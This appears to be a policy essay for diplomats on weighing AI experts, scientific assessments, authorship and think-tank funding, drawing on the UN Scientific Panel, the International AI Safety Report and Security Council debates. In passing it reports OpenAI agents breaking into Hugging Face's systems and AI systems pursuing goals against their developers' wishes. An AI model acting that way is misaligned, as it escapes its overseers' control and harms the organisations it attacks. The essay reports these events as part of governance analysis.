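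Altman headed OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, and Delangue headed the company they had attacked. A parliamentary committee would have asked both men why the test environment failed, how long OpenAI took to notice and what it had changed since, but at the Council each gave a speech. Delangue did ask companies to share full records of what their agents do, and such records would have helped answer these questions.

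States accepted more of the experts' diagnosis than of their remedies. France's foreign minister said that people's ability to understand, assess and control AI had to keep pace with its capabilities, and Britain's foreign secretary asked for transparency from companies and better protection against AI accidents. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. These statements don't show whether any of the governments had changed its position, since ministers can borrow an expert's words for a policy they already have.

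The Council also held an informal interactive dialogue on AI on 2 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. Such dialogues are private, and members talk with invited guests instead of reading statements. This makes them better for questions, although the public gets no record of the answers. By contrast, the Secretary-General used the public meeting on AI and drones on 24 November to say that killer robots "must have no place in our future", as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports.

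### How a layperson can choose between experts

LeCun told the Council that there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI. Less than two years later, Bengio told it that the dangers were imminent. Delegates who can't follow the technical arguments still have to decide how much to believe each expert.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

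**Arguments.** Goldman distinguishes between judging an argument directly and judging how an expert performs in debate. A layperson often can't judge the argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other repeats himself. This is weak evidence, because some people are better at debating, but the Council does not get even this evidence. LeCun and Bengio spoke at different meetings and never had to answer each other there. They debated in Toronto in June 2023, each with a partner, on whether AI research poses an existential threat, and the audience's votes moved by only a few percentage points. A president could invite two experts who disagree to the same meeting and give each five minutes to reply to the other.

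**Agreement.** Counting experts helps only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Suppose a delegate thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then hears it from an expert who judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. The delegate should now think it 80% likely. If a second, equally good expert confirms it independently, the probability rises to 94%:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

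If the second expert always repeats the first, the figure stays at 80%. Real experts fall in between. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so he and Altman share some history as well as a commercial interest. Bengio co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, which had published its own account of the Hugging Face attack that month, so the panel's account and his testimony aren't independent sources.

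Surveys are better than a panel that one government has picked. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. So neither Bengio's worry nor LeCun's lack of it was a fringe view even then. The survey is now old and predates agents like those of 2026.

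Credentials don't help much in this case. LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton for work on the methods behind modern AI. The award shows that both know how AI systems learn, but it is weaker evidence that either can predict what a company, a criminal or a government will do with them.

**Interests.** In December 2024 Meta was giving away its Llama models, and LeCun told the Council that people had downloaded them 650 million times. He concluded that free, open models should dominate, which was also Meta's strategy. He has since left Meta to start a company that builds systems to learn about the physical world, so he still gains if investors believe that language models will never understand it.

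Bengio has interests too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop AI that is safe by design, and in 2026 he asked the Council for international agreements to promote that kind of work. He doesn't sell AI, and his life would have been easier if he had not spent years telling his own field that it was endangering people. But people who have staked their reputations on a warning may find it hard to take back.

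Altman brought up the companies' interests himself, acknowledging that many people see their warnings as a marketing stunt. He answered that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. This is the right kind of answer, because the motives of people who describe an attack matter much less once the victim has published its records. Altman's motives matter more when he makes promises about how OpenAI will behave, because nobody can check those yet.

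Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. For example, people who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

LeCun's record on the limits of language models is poor. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He told the Council on 19 December 2024 that current systems could not really reason and plan. The next day OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and seven months later AI models achieved gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad.

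LeCun could reply, with some justification, that he was talking about the systems of 2024, and mainly about the physical world, where AI still lags. But he also told the Council that machines able to reason and plan would be very different from current ones, and the agents of 2026 are still language models with a lot of extra training. He also predicted that open models would "inevitably" dominate. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed, lead most of the tests. He gave no date, so that prediction could still come true.

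Bengio warned in 2023 that AI systems might pursue goals against their developers' wishes, and in 2026 some of them did, on real computers. He has been right about the direction of events, which counts against LeCun's confidence that future systems will do our bidding. But the summer's incidents were far from catastrophic, and people who had expected only minor accidents could also say that they had been right. Predictions that use words like "imminent" or "inevitably" are hard to score.

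Bengio and LeCun disagree mainly about whether anyone will be able to control AI that surpasses people, and much less about when it will arrive. Bengio's 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, or 2028 to 2043. If LeCun's "decade or two" referred to the same thing, he meant roughly 2034 to 2044. Delegates who remember LeCun as the sceptic may be surprised that he expected machines cleverer than people within about twenty years.

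Goldman's criteria therefore give a delegate a reason to trust Bengio more about what AI agents are already doing, and to discount LeCun's claims about what the next models won't be able to do. They don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. A president could get better evidence by asking every witness for two or three probabilities in writing, such as the chance that an AI agent will cause more than a billion dollars of damage by the end of 2027. After a few years, the Council could compare these forecasts with what happened and use the results to decide which witnesses to invite back.

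### When a witness withholds the evidence

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased AI models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Hardly any delegate could examine the claim. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

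The secrecy makes sense, since publishing the method could help criminals before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. But secrecy also removes the first of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, so a delegate has to rely on the other four and on how people who have seen the evidence act.

The best reason to believe the claim is that specialists outside the companies have confirmed it. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency employs people who can judge the mathematics, and it would be embarrassed if a false alarm made British companies waste money. However, it learned of the discovery from the US government, so its statement is good evidence that the mathematics is sound but weaker evidence that the US has shared everything.

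The parties have also acted as if they believe it. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Replacing cryptography is slow and expensive, so these decisions are more convincing than a press release.

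The claim is also more credible because two rivals made the discovery separately, although we have only their word for that. OpenAI had produced its Yang-Mills proof only weeks before, which supports them as well. And a false claim about mathematics would probably be exposed once other researchers looked for the weaknesses. But both companies gain from seeming to have extraordinary models. That would be a serious objection to most claims about an unreleased model, but anyone raising it here would have to explain why two governments' experts had gone along with the claim.

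A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that received no briefing can still check several things:

- It can read the American and British notices and see what they tell network owners to do, and by when.
- It can connect to the companies' public servers during 2027 and see which algorithms they offer. If they have not switched by July, they have either missed their deadline or become less worried.
- It can ask its own mathematicians which widely used algorithms the post-quantum standards replace. That narrows the list of suspects, though it doesn't identify the weak ones.
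- It can ask for a demonstration. The ministry would make up a fresh problem, such as a key that nobody else has seen, and the companies would try to break it without explaining how. Since the weaknesses are apparently not an immediate threat, the key might have to be shorter than those in real use.

The companies would probably refuse the last request, because agreeing would reveal which algorithm is weak. It would be easier for them to publish a digital fingerprint of their written results now and the results themselves later. Anyone could then confirm that the text had not changed, as long as the weakness isn't in the method that makes the fingerprint. This would prove only that the companies had written something by that date, but it would make the discovery harder to exaggerate afterwards.

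The ministry can't find out how serious the weaknesses are, or who can already exploit them. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance. That is reassuring, but it is a news report about research the ministry can't see. The US government, which heard first, also runs one of the world's largest agencies for intercepting communications. A foreign diplomat may well believe the discovery is real and still suspect that Washington will use it before everyone else has had time to switch.

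In September, Altman asked the Security Council for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. Ten weeks later, such a channel evidently existed between two companies and the US and British governments. Delegates from other countries could reasonably ask how their governments can join. In the meantime, the ministry can start listing the systems that use the older algorithms. It will need that list to prepare for quantum computers, even if the weaknesses turn out to be minor.

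## Deciding who writes, who approves and whose name appears

A witness at the Security Council speaks under their own name, but a scientific assessment may have a hundred contributors, and sometimes governments can change its wording before anyone else reads it. A delegate who quotes an assessment should know who had final say over its wording, because that affects how far to trust a sentence and how easily another government can disown it.

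### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

The IPCC, whose forecasts Bosetti and colleagues showed to negotiators in Paris, involves governments at almost every stage. The AI researcher Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, and the former UN negotiator Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describe the main steps:

1. All member states meet in a plenary, which decides the rules. Governments also help define the questions that the scientists will examine.
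2. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau chooses the authors from among them, with an eye to expertise, region, gender and discipline.
3. The authors review the research in three working groups. They don't vote. They discuss a point until they agree, and if they can't, they describe the uncertainty in fixed terms such as "likely".
4. Outside experts and governments review the drafts, in several rounds.
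5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which means that they agree each sentence before publication.

The last step makes it hard for a government to dispute the science later, because its own delegates accepted the wording. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this step with securing the support of all 195 participating governments. They also list its drawbacks: approval is slow, it brings political negotiation into a scientific text, and governments may soften what they dislike.

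When every government can object to any sentence in a summary, a cautious sentence has a much better chance of getting through than a bold one. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, 86% of sentences would draw at least one objection. Real governments object in blocs, and most objections presumably end in a rewording. The experts remain responsible for the full report, so a delegate who suspects that the summary is too mild can compare it with the report's chapters.

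A full cycle takes six or seven years, so an AI assessment published on that schedule in 2026 would have started by 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

### The International AI Safety Report and its chair

The UK-commissioned assessment is produced much faster because one person can settle arguments. For the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) let Bengio, as Chair, choose the writers and decide the final scope and wording. Each country at the Bletchley summit, as well as the UN, could nominate one member of an advisory panel, which the EU and the OECD have since joined. The panel had to meet at least twice per report to comment on drafts. If its members could not agree, the Chair decided, and anyone who still objected could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

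*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for the second edition, in which the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. It names 33 writers besides the Chair and gives an employer for nearly all of them. Specialists read early drafts. Comments on a full draft then came from the advisory panel, from 24 senior advisers, and from reviewers at civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

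Governments therefore see the text early but can't block it. Many of their nominees are well placed to report home. About half of the national nominees worked for ministries or state agencies, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025. Others were academics, such as China's nominee Yi Zeng, who had addressed the Security Council in 2023.

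A government that can't block a report can still stop taking part in it. The American nominee in July 2025 was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. The report must have lost some influence without the country that has the most advanced AI companies, but if the United States had held a veto, the report might not have been published.

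The whole process took about a year. Bengio's team also published shorter updates between editions. One, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities in October, and another, by Bengio and colleagues, covered technical safeguards in November. Both updates name their writers, so a short deadline isn't a good reason to leave names out.

The report's main weakness is that it depends heavily on Bengio and on Britain. The secretariat has nine people from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright, and the UK government (2025) has promised to provide the secretariat only until the report finds a long-term international home. Bommasani, one of the 33 writers, considers it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but does not think it creates consensus.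 Its writers gather the research and point out where scientists already agree, but don't bring scientists together to settle their disagreements.

### The UN Scientific Panel's independence

The General Assembly appointed the UN Scientific Panel's 40 members for three years. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Secretary-General recommended the final list. No country may have more than two nationals on the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

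Neither governments nor the UN can edit or approve what the Panel writes. But a week after publication, Tucker and colleagues complained that it was unclear whether states could filter the Panel's work.

Some governments opposed the Panel despite its independence. The resolution that created it passed by consensus, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios had firmly rejected global governance of AI, so line-by-line approval would probably not have won US support. Velasco and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which the United States, Canada and Australia rejected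 an international assessment of agricultural science that more than 400 experts had worked on between 2005 and 2008.

Nationality is also a rough guide to where members work. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, four of the eight Africans are professors in Europe or North America. Only two members are American, but at least seven have posts at American universities or companies. Someone who left Senegal for Princeton may understand both places very well, but a delegate who goes by nationality will overestimate how many members live with the problems of a country that imports its AI. The list at the front of the Panel's report gives only names and countries, so readers have to go to the website to learn who employs each member.

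The two AI assessments share several people besides Bengio. Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf all sit on the UN Scientific Panel. Ravindran was also India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and Ludermir and Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN Scientific Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel. A delegate should therefore count agreement between the two reports as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

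The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and launched its report four months later, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It postponed wider consultation with outside experts.

The Panel can move even faster with thematic briefs, which are short reports on a single issue. Oweke writes that these receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The first brief dealt with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, two days before Bengio addressed the Security Council. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), prints one sentence of a member's quotation twice, a harmless slip that suggests there was little time for checking.

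| Document | Time to produce | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Climate assessment | 6 to 7 years | Governments, on the summary |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | About a year | The Chair and writing team |
| UN Scientific Panel's report, July 2026 | About four months | The Panel |
| UN Scientific Panel's first thematic brief | About two months after the incident | The Panel |

The faster documents are more useful for claims about what AI agents can do now, even though they get less review. A delegate who wants to put a claim into an agreement would avoid a lot of argument by citing a text that governments have already accepted, but no such text exists for AI.

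### What developing and rich countries wanted

Countries disagreed about keeping governments out. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. He wrote in June 2026 that his bloc wanted governments to be able to give the Panel guidance on administration and governance, and to have a bigger role in nominating experts. The Global North, he wrote, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

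Oweke describes the link his side wanted as "tenuous", which makes the request sound modest. A European negotiator might have called the same link the first step towards climate-style approval.

The developing countries probably had practical reasons. Most leading AI researchers work in a few rich countries and China, and a government in Kampala or Port Moresby has few other ways to get its concerns onto a scientific agenda. But governments could also have used the same channel to try to remove findings about surveillance or their own companies. The Panel has to report every year, so even a short round of government comments would have taken up a good part of its time.

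The result is closer to the northern position. Governments can propose candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members, but they have no formal part in the work after that.

North and South did agree on protecting the Panel from technology companies and from the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donor money, fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and were unwilling to give the secretariat to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Yet ODET now coordinates the secretariat, together with staff from other agencies, and the United Nations says it may give "substantive support" if the Panel asks. The Panel may well need that support, but it goes beyond the help governments wanted the UN to provide.

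In the IPCC, the plenary decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and make decisions. The resolution on the UN Scientific Panel doesn't specify who should settle these matters or how, because governments could not agree on more detail. Oweke concludes that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves.

### Authors the reader cannot see

Delegates also receive many texts whose real authors are unknown or are not the people named on them. There are often good reasons for this, but each kind of hidden authorship calls for a different precaution.

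A non-paper is a document that circulates in a negotiation without formal attribution, so that governments can test an idea without committing themselves to it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy used one in the negotiations over the EU AI Act to propose codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Journalists soon obtained it, and the three governments' role became public. Other non-papers stay unattributed. Delegates can still judge a proposal in them on its merits, but they can't rely on a test result until someone finds its source.

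Some texts, such as the UN's page of questions and answers about the Panel, carry only an institution's name. The press release on the Hugging Face brief is harder to attribute because it mixes findings with comment. It includes the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without quotation marks or a named speaker, and its press contacts work for ODET. A delegate who quotes that line as the judgement of 40 scientists may be quoting a press officer, and should first check whether it appears in the brief.

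Catalogues can add to the confusion about authorship. The Panel wrote the later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, and ODET is only supposed to support it, but the UN Innovation Network's page on the brief lists "UN Secretariat - ODET" as the responsible UN entity.

A secretariat may also draft text that experts or governments then adopt as their own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is fairly open about this. It names three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting, and says they answer to the Panel on content. It also names nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, five of them from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which have their own AI programmes. The lists don't show who drafted each passage, which would be useful to know wherever the Panel discusses how well existing UN instruments work.

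Outside advisers sometimes write the statements that national delegates read out. In the climate talks of the 1990s, lawyers from FIELD, a London-based organisation, advised the Alliance of Small Island States and helped it draft its proposals. Small states with one disarmament diplomat in Geneva have good reason to accept similar help on AI, and a position is still their own if their government agrees to it. But listeners risk counting the same evidence more than once, because three delegations that make the same claim about AI agents in nearly the same words may all be relying on one source.

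Finally, an AI model may have written part of the text. Several of the diplomats Foloppe interviewed use AI to draft speeches, and researchers who brief them use it too. At least five links in the footnotes of the paper by Velasco and colleagues contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies. The tags show that somebody found those pages through ChatGPT, which is an ordinary way to search, but not that ChatGPT wrote any of the text. The paper has no statement about AI use.

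In December 2025, Velasco and colleagues also wrote incorrectly that the UN had announced the Panel's members that year. The General Assembly did not appoint them until February 2026. People made mistakes like this long before chatbots existed. Readers would have known which parts to check if the paper had included a note such as "we used ChatGPT to find sources and read each one ourselves".

### Whether to name the authors

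Anonymity lets people be frank. Bhila's diplomats would probably not have said that they waited to see what their partners thought, or traded away a position on weapons, if their names had been attached. Scientists can face similar pressure. Some members of the UN Scientific Panel come from countries where contradicting the government can end a career, and because all 40 members issue the report together, it is hard to blame any one of them for a sentence.

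A collective text can also direct attention to the evidence. But many people treat the International AI Safety Report as Bengio's opinion, although 33 others wrote it with him. His admirers may accept it too easily, and people who think he exaggerates the dangers may not read it.

But a reader who doesn't know the authors can't judge what they know or what they might want. Because Oweke's name is on his account, a reader can learn from his biography that he was in the negotiations, so he is worth listening to, and that he worked for one side, so his description of the other needs some caution.

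The same is true of Velasco and colleagues, who call the choice of an independent expert panel for AI "a good one". Velasco heads AI policy at ODET, the office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, as the paper discloses on its last page. If the United Nations University had published it under its own name alone, the paper would have looked like an outside assessment. Velasco also helped write the Safety Report, which makes her better informed and less detached.

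The case for naming authors is stronger when the text makes technical claims, because delegates without technical staff have to rely on expertise they can't test. Anonymity is easier to defend for a summary of what diplomats said in a private meeting. Even then, the organisers can say how many diplomats, officials and company representatives took part.

However, naming people on a report doesn't automatically make them responsible for its content. Bengio and colleagues state that the Safety Report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual who wrote or advised on it. The members of the UN Scientific Panel affirm their broad agreement with the panel's findings, so they have endorsed their text more clearly than the Safety Report's writers have, even though their individual contributions are harder to see.

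It is possible to name people without tying each of them to a sentence. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, use a footnote to say which of the three contributed most. A ministry or think tank could put something like this at the end of a briefing paper:

> Two members of the technology unit drafted this paper, and an outside engineer checked the test results. Their names are below. The legal department was allowed to change the wording, and it changed paragraph 6. We used an AI model to find sources and shorten the text. The engineer disagrees with paragraph 4, for the reason given in the note.

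This takes five sentences, and it covers everyone who could have influenced the text.

### Recording disagreement

The UN Scientific Panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. In its disclaimer, it writes that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It adds that agreement is broad "but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

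Tucker and colleagues object that this smooths over the disagreements the Panel ought to bring out. They argue that forty experts from different fields and regions are bound to differ, and that the value of an independent panel is in showing where they disagree.

The Panel lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It explains, for example, that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because researchers make different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and what new tasks it will create. But this is disagreement among researchers in general, not among the Panel's members, so a delegate can't tell how many members doubt a statistic about water use or reject the warning about "catastrophic outcomes". Some of the 40 experts may even have opposed the definition of AI that Salvaggio criticised as their consensus.

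Lack of time is a partial excuse. Forty people who had never worked together had four months, and just finding out where they disagreed would have taken many of their meetings. But writing a footnote takes less time than writing a sentence that everyone can accept.

Bommasani reports that the IPCC may record dissent by describing alternative interpretations and attaching comments from authors or reviewers who disagree. The Safety Report's rules allow dissent in footnotes and appendices, but only from members of the advisory panel.

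Morse and colleagues went further, proposing that a council of 40 states review the UN Scientific Panel's annual report. The experts would include every credible position on a disputed point, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. Two thirds of the council, or 27 states, would have to agree to change the text, so no single government could rewrite a finding. But the council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the report, so 14 states could block it. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

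The Panel could record its own members' disagreements without any help from governments. With invented numbers, an entry might read:

> The length of the software tasks that the best AI agents can complete about half the time will keep doubling at least every seven months until the end of 2027. Of the 40 members, 26 consider this likely (at least 66%). Eight consider it unlikely (at most 33%), mainly because longer tasks require judgement that current training does not reward. Six gave no view, because the question is outside their field.

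A delegate would learn how large the minority is and why it disagrees, and could check in 2028 which group was right. Nobody's name appears, so the entry keeps much of the protection of anonymity.

Counting members' votes can give non-specialists too much weight. The Panel includes an expert on children's rights online and a physicist who measures space radiation, and their votes on AI agents shouldn't outweigh those of the few members who build agents. Letting members abstain helps, as long as they are honest about what they don't know. The Panel could also report separately how the specialists voted.

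Governments that dislike a finding would quote the minority, much as Russia used the experts' uncertainty at the Security Council in 2023. But a vague disclaimer is easier to exploit, because a government can claim that members refused to endorse whichever sentence it dislikes. An entry that records eight opponents out of 40 at least limits what a government can claim.

Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings and to state what level of agreement counts as consensus. Defining consensus would take little work, and the Panel could do it before its next annual report, which is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Publishing summaries is riskier, since members might save their objections for private calls. Before then, a delegate can ask a member directly which findings that member would not have signed alone.

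## Disclosing funding and judging think-tank influence

Delegates need to know who paid for a briefing as well as who wrote it. They get most AI briefings free, so someone else pays the researchers, and that funder often has a view on how the negotiation should end.

### Why delegations accept the help

The Future of Life Institute has more than 40 full-time staff, while each of the diplomats Bhila interviewed single-handedly covered all of disarmament in Geneva. The institute wrote its five-page fact sheet to "support delegations" at the Global Dialogue and organized it by the meeting's four themes. The UN Scientific Panel's report was 58 pages long and came out only days before the meeting, so a delegate with one free evening would sensibly start with the fact sheet.

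This kind of help gives a think tank several ways to influence a negotiation. The choice of topic is the easiest to overlook. The Future of Life Institute's fact sheet has nine paragraphs on safety, six on opportunities, five on human rights and three on closing the gap between countries. The sheet looks complete because it covers every theme, but for many developing countries the gap is the main subject. A delegate from one of these countries who relied on it would have arrived with three times as much material on safety, which is other countries' priority, as on the gap.

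A company can also affect which evidence a report uses without contacting its writers. In flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a security blogger complains that the Panel's box on dangerous cyber capabilities relies on two pages by Anthropic and a post by Mozilla, which takes part in Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws. The blogger contrasts these with AISLE's tests, in which freely available models reproduced some of Anthropic's showcase results. AISLE also has an interest, because it sells AI security tools, but a panel with a mandate to record disagreement should have mentioned both sets of evidence.

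Think-tank influence is easiest to trace in draft wording, at least when think tanks publish their proposals. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that the future UN panel have an industry advisory council, including large developers and smaller firms, and a second council for civil society. The United Nations describes a panel that can form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but mentions neither council, so the proposal seems to have failed. Outsiders can't make the same comparison when a researcher emails a suggested sentence to a friendly delegate.

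Training, secondments and repeated contact leave much less evidence. A course organiser decides which questions delegates learn to ask, and a researcher who answered the last urgent question will probably get the next call. A secondment, in which an organisation lends a member of staff, gives access to drafts that delegates never see. The nearest documented case involves Mila, Bengio's research institute in Canada. The one person the UK government named in the secretariat of its first AI safety assessment in 2024 came from Mila. The government also thanked five British organisations for their comments, including its own AI Safety Institute. Mila reports that several members of its community also contributed to the UN Scientific Panel's report.

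Advisers other than think tanks also have something to gain. According to Oweke, UN agencies have advised governments on rules and procedure in ways that also benefited the agencies.

### Three organisations and their money

Three organisations that try to inform governments about AI show how differently money and opinion can be connected.

The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". Its fact sheet names no funder. Its largest gift by far, worth several hundred million dollars, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the same year Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large investment round. A delegate would want to know about that connection, because three of the sheet's 24 notes cite Anthropic's own documents.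 The connection doesn't mean the institute speaks for Anthropic, since the prohibition on superintelligence that the institute wants would hurt the company badly.

Researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, on another side of the debate, want governments to pay more attention to the harms of existing systems and to the responsibility of the companies that make them. Virginia Dignum, who leads the lab, advises UNESCO, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Tucker and colleagues, who work there, disclose that the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation support the lab and that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. This is much better than the fact sheet, which has no such disclosure. It lets readers notice that Tucker and colleagues criticise the Panel for taking money "rooted in technology-sector wealth", although the Wallenberg fortune includes a large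 stake in Ericsson. Readers can also notice that the first item in their list of existing rules that the Panel should have built on is the AI Act, a law made by the EU, which supports the lab.

The International Chamber of Commerce represents industry and has observer status at the UN General Assembly. It gets its money from membership fees, which companies and local chambers of commerce pay, and from settling business disputes. It wants AI rules that are flexible and similar from country to country. Delegates can guess most of this from its name, so it needs a disclosure statement less than an organisation with "institute" or "initiative" in its name does.

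Researchers at all three probably believe what they write. Donors seldom need to change anyone's mind, because they can look for people who already agree with them and pay for more staff, better reports and flights to Geneva. Even if a delegate finds no sign that a donor dictated a conclusion, they should ask who holds the opposite view and could not afford to come.

### The dispute over the UN Scientific Panel

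The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to be independent of companies and governments, so its critics reasonably expect more of it than of a campaign group. On the last page of the Panel's report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder. It says the Panel could not have done its work without them.

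Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel does not disclose the amounts or conditions of its funding, or the split between money and in-kind help. They add that this is "not evidence of capture". Two other facts make the funding less worrying. The three donor governments have four nationals on the Panel, but the United States and China, which are not listed as donors, also have four between them. Tech Policy Press has also received grants from the Omidyar Network, and these evidently didn't stop it from publishing the criticism.

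The members' jobs are a more serious matter. Oweke counted four of the 40 whose main job is at a large American technology company. Judging by the biographies from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The count leaves out Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own AI models, and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. If the count also includes members who founded or run smaller firms, and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, 11 of the 40 have worked for or started a technology company.

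When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Ukraine supported the Panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This was presumably Neznamov, the only Russian member. The Panel later cited an article from a Sberbank company about the bank's own AI model. The neighbouring references cover models from France, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan and South Korea, so the Panel was probably just listing examples. Neznamov may have had nothing to do with the citation, but the Panel could have said so in a one-line note.

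The rules of the climate panel, the IPCC, help separate the different kinds of complaint about the Panel. The IPCC (2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Bias is a strongly held point of view, so a person who believes something but gains nothing from it has no conflict. The IPCC addresses bias by appointing people who disagree with each other, and addresses a conflict by removing the interest or keeping the person out of the decision.

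By this standard, a research director at Meta who assesses Meta's models has a conflict of interest. Bengio's belief that AI could escape human control is a bias in the IPCC's sense, even if he is right. Tucker and colleagues say that the Panel's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophe matches the research interests of its most prominent members. Disclosing members' finances would not address this complaint, because it is about bias.

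The harshest accusation came in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one such tie was already public. Early donors to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, include Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

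These ties show where money went. Anyone who concludes that they affected the Panel's findings has to assume that the donors wanted particular findings and that Bengio would have written something else without them. Bengio was warning about loss of control in 2023, before LawZero started in 2025, which counts against the second assumption. It is also unclear what an investor in Anthropic would want, because reports of powerful AI might raise the value of the shares, but strict international rules might lower it.

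The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" is also less damaging than it sounds, because an organisation that checks the interests of 40 experts will nearly always find some conflicts. The United Nations says members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed these declarations before it nominated anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (staying out of a discussion). Kahl considers this a good example of how to manage conflicts.

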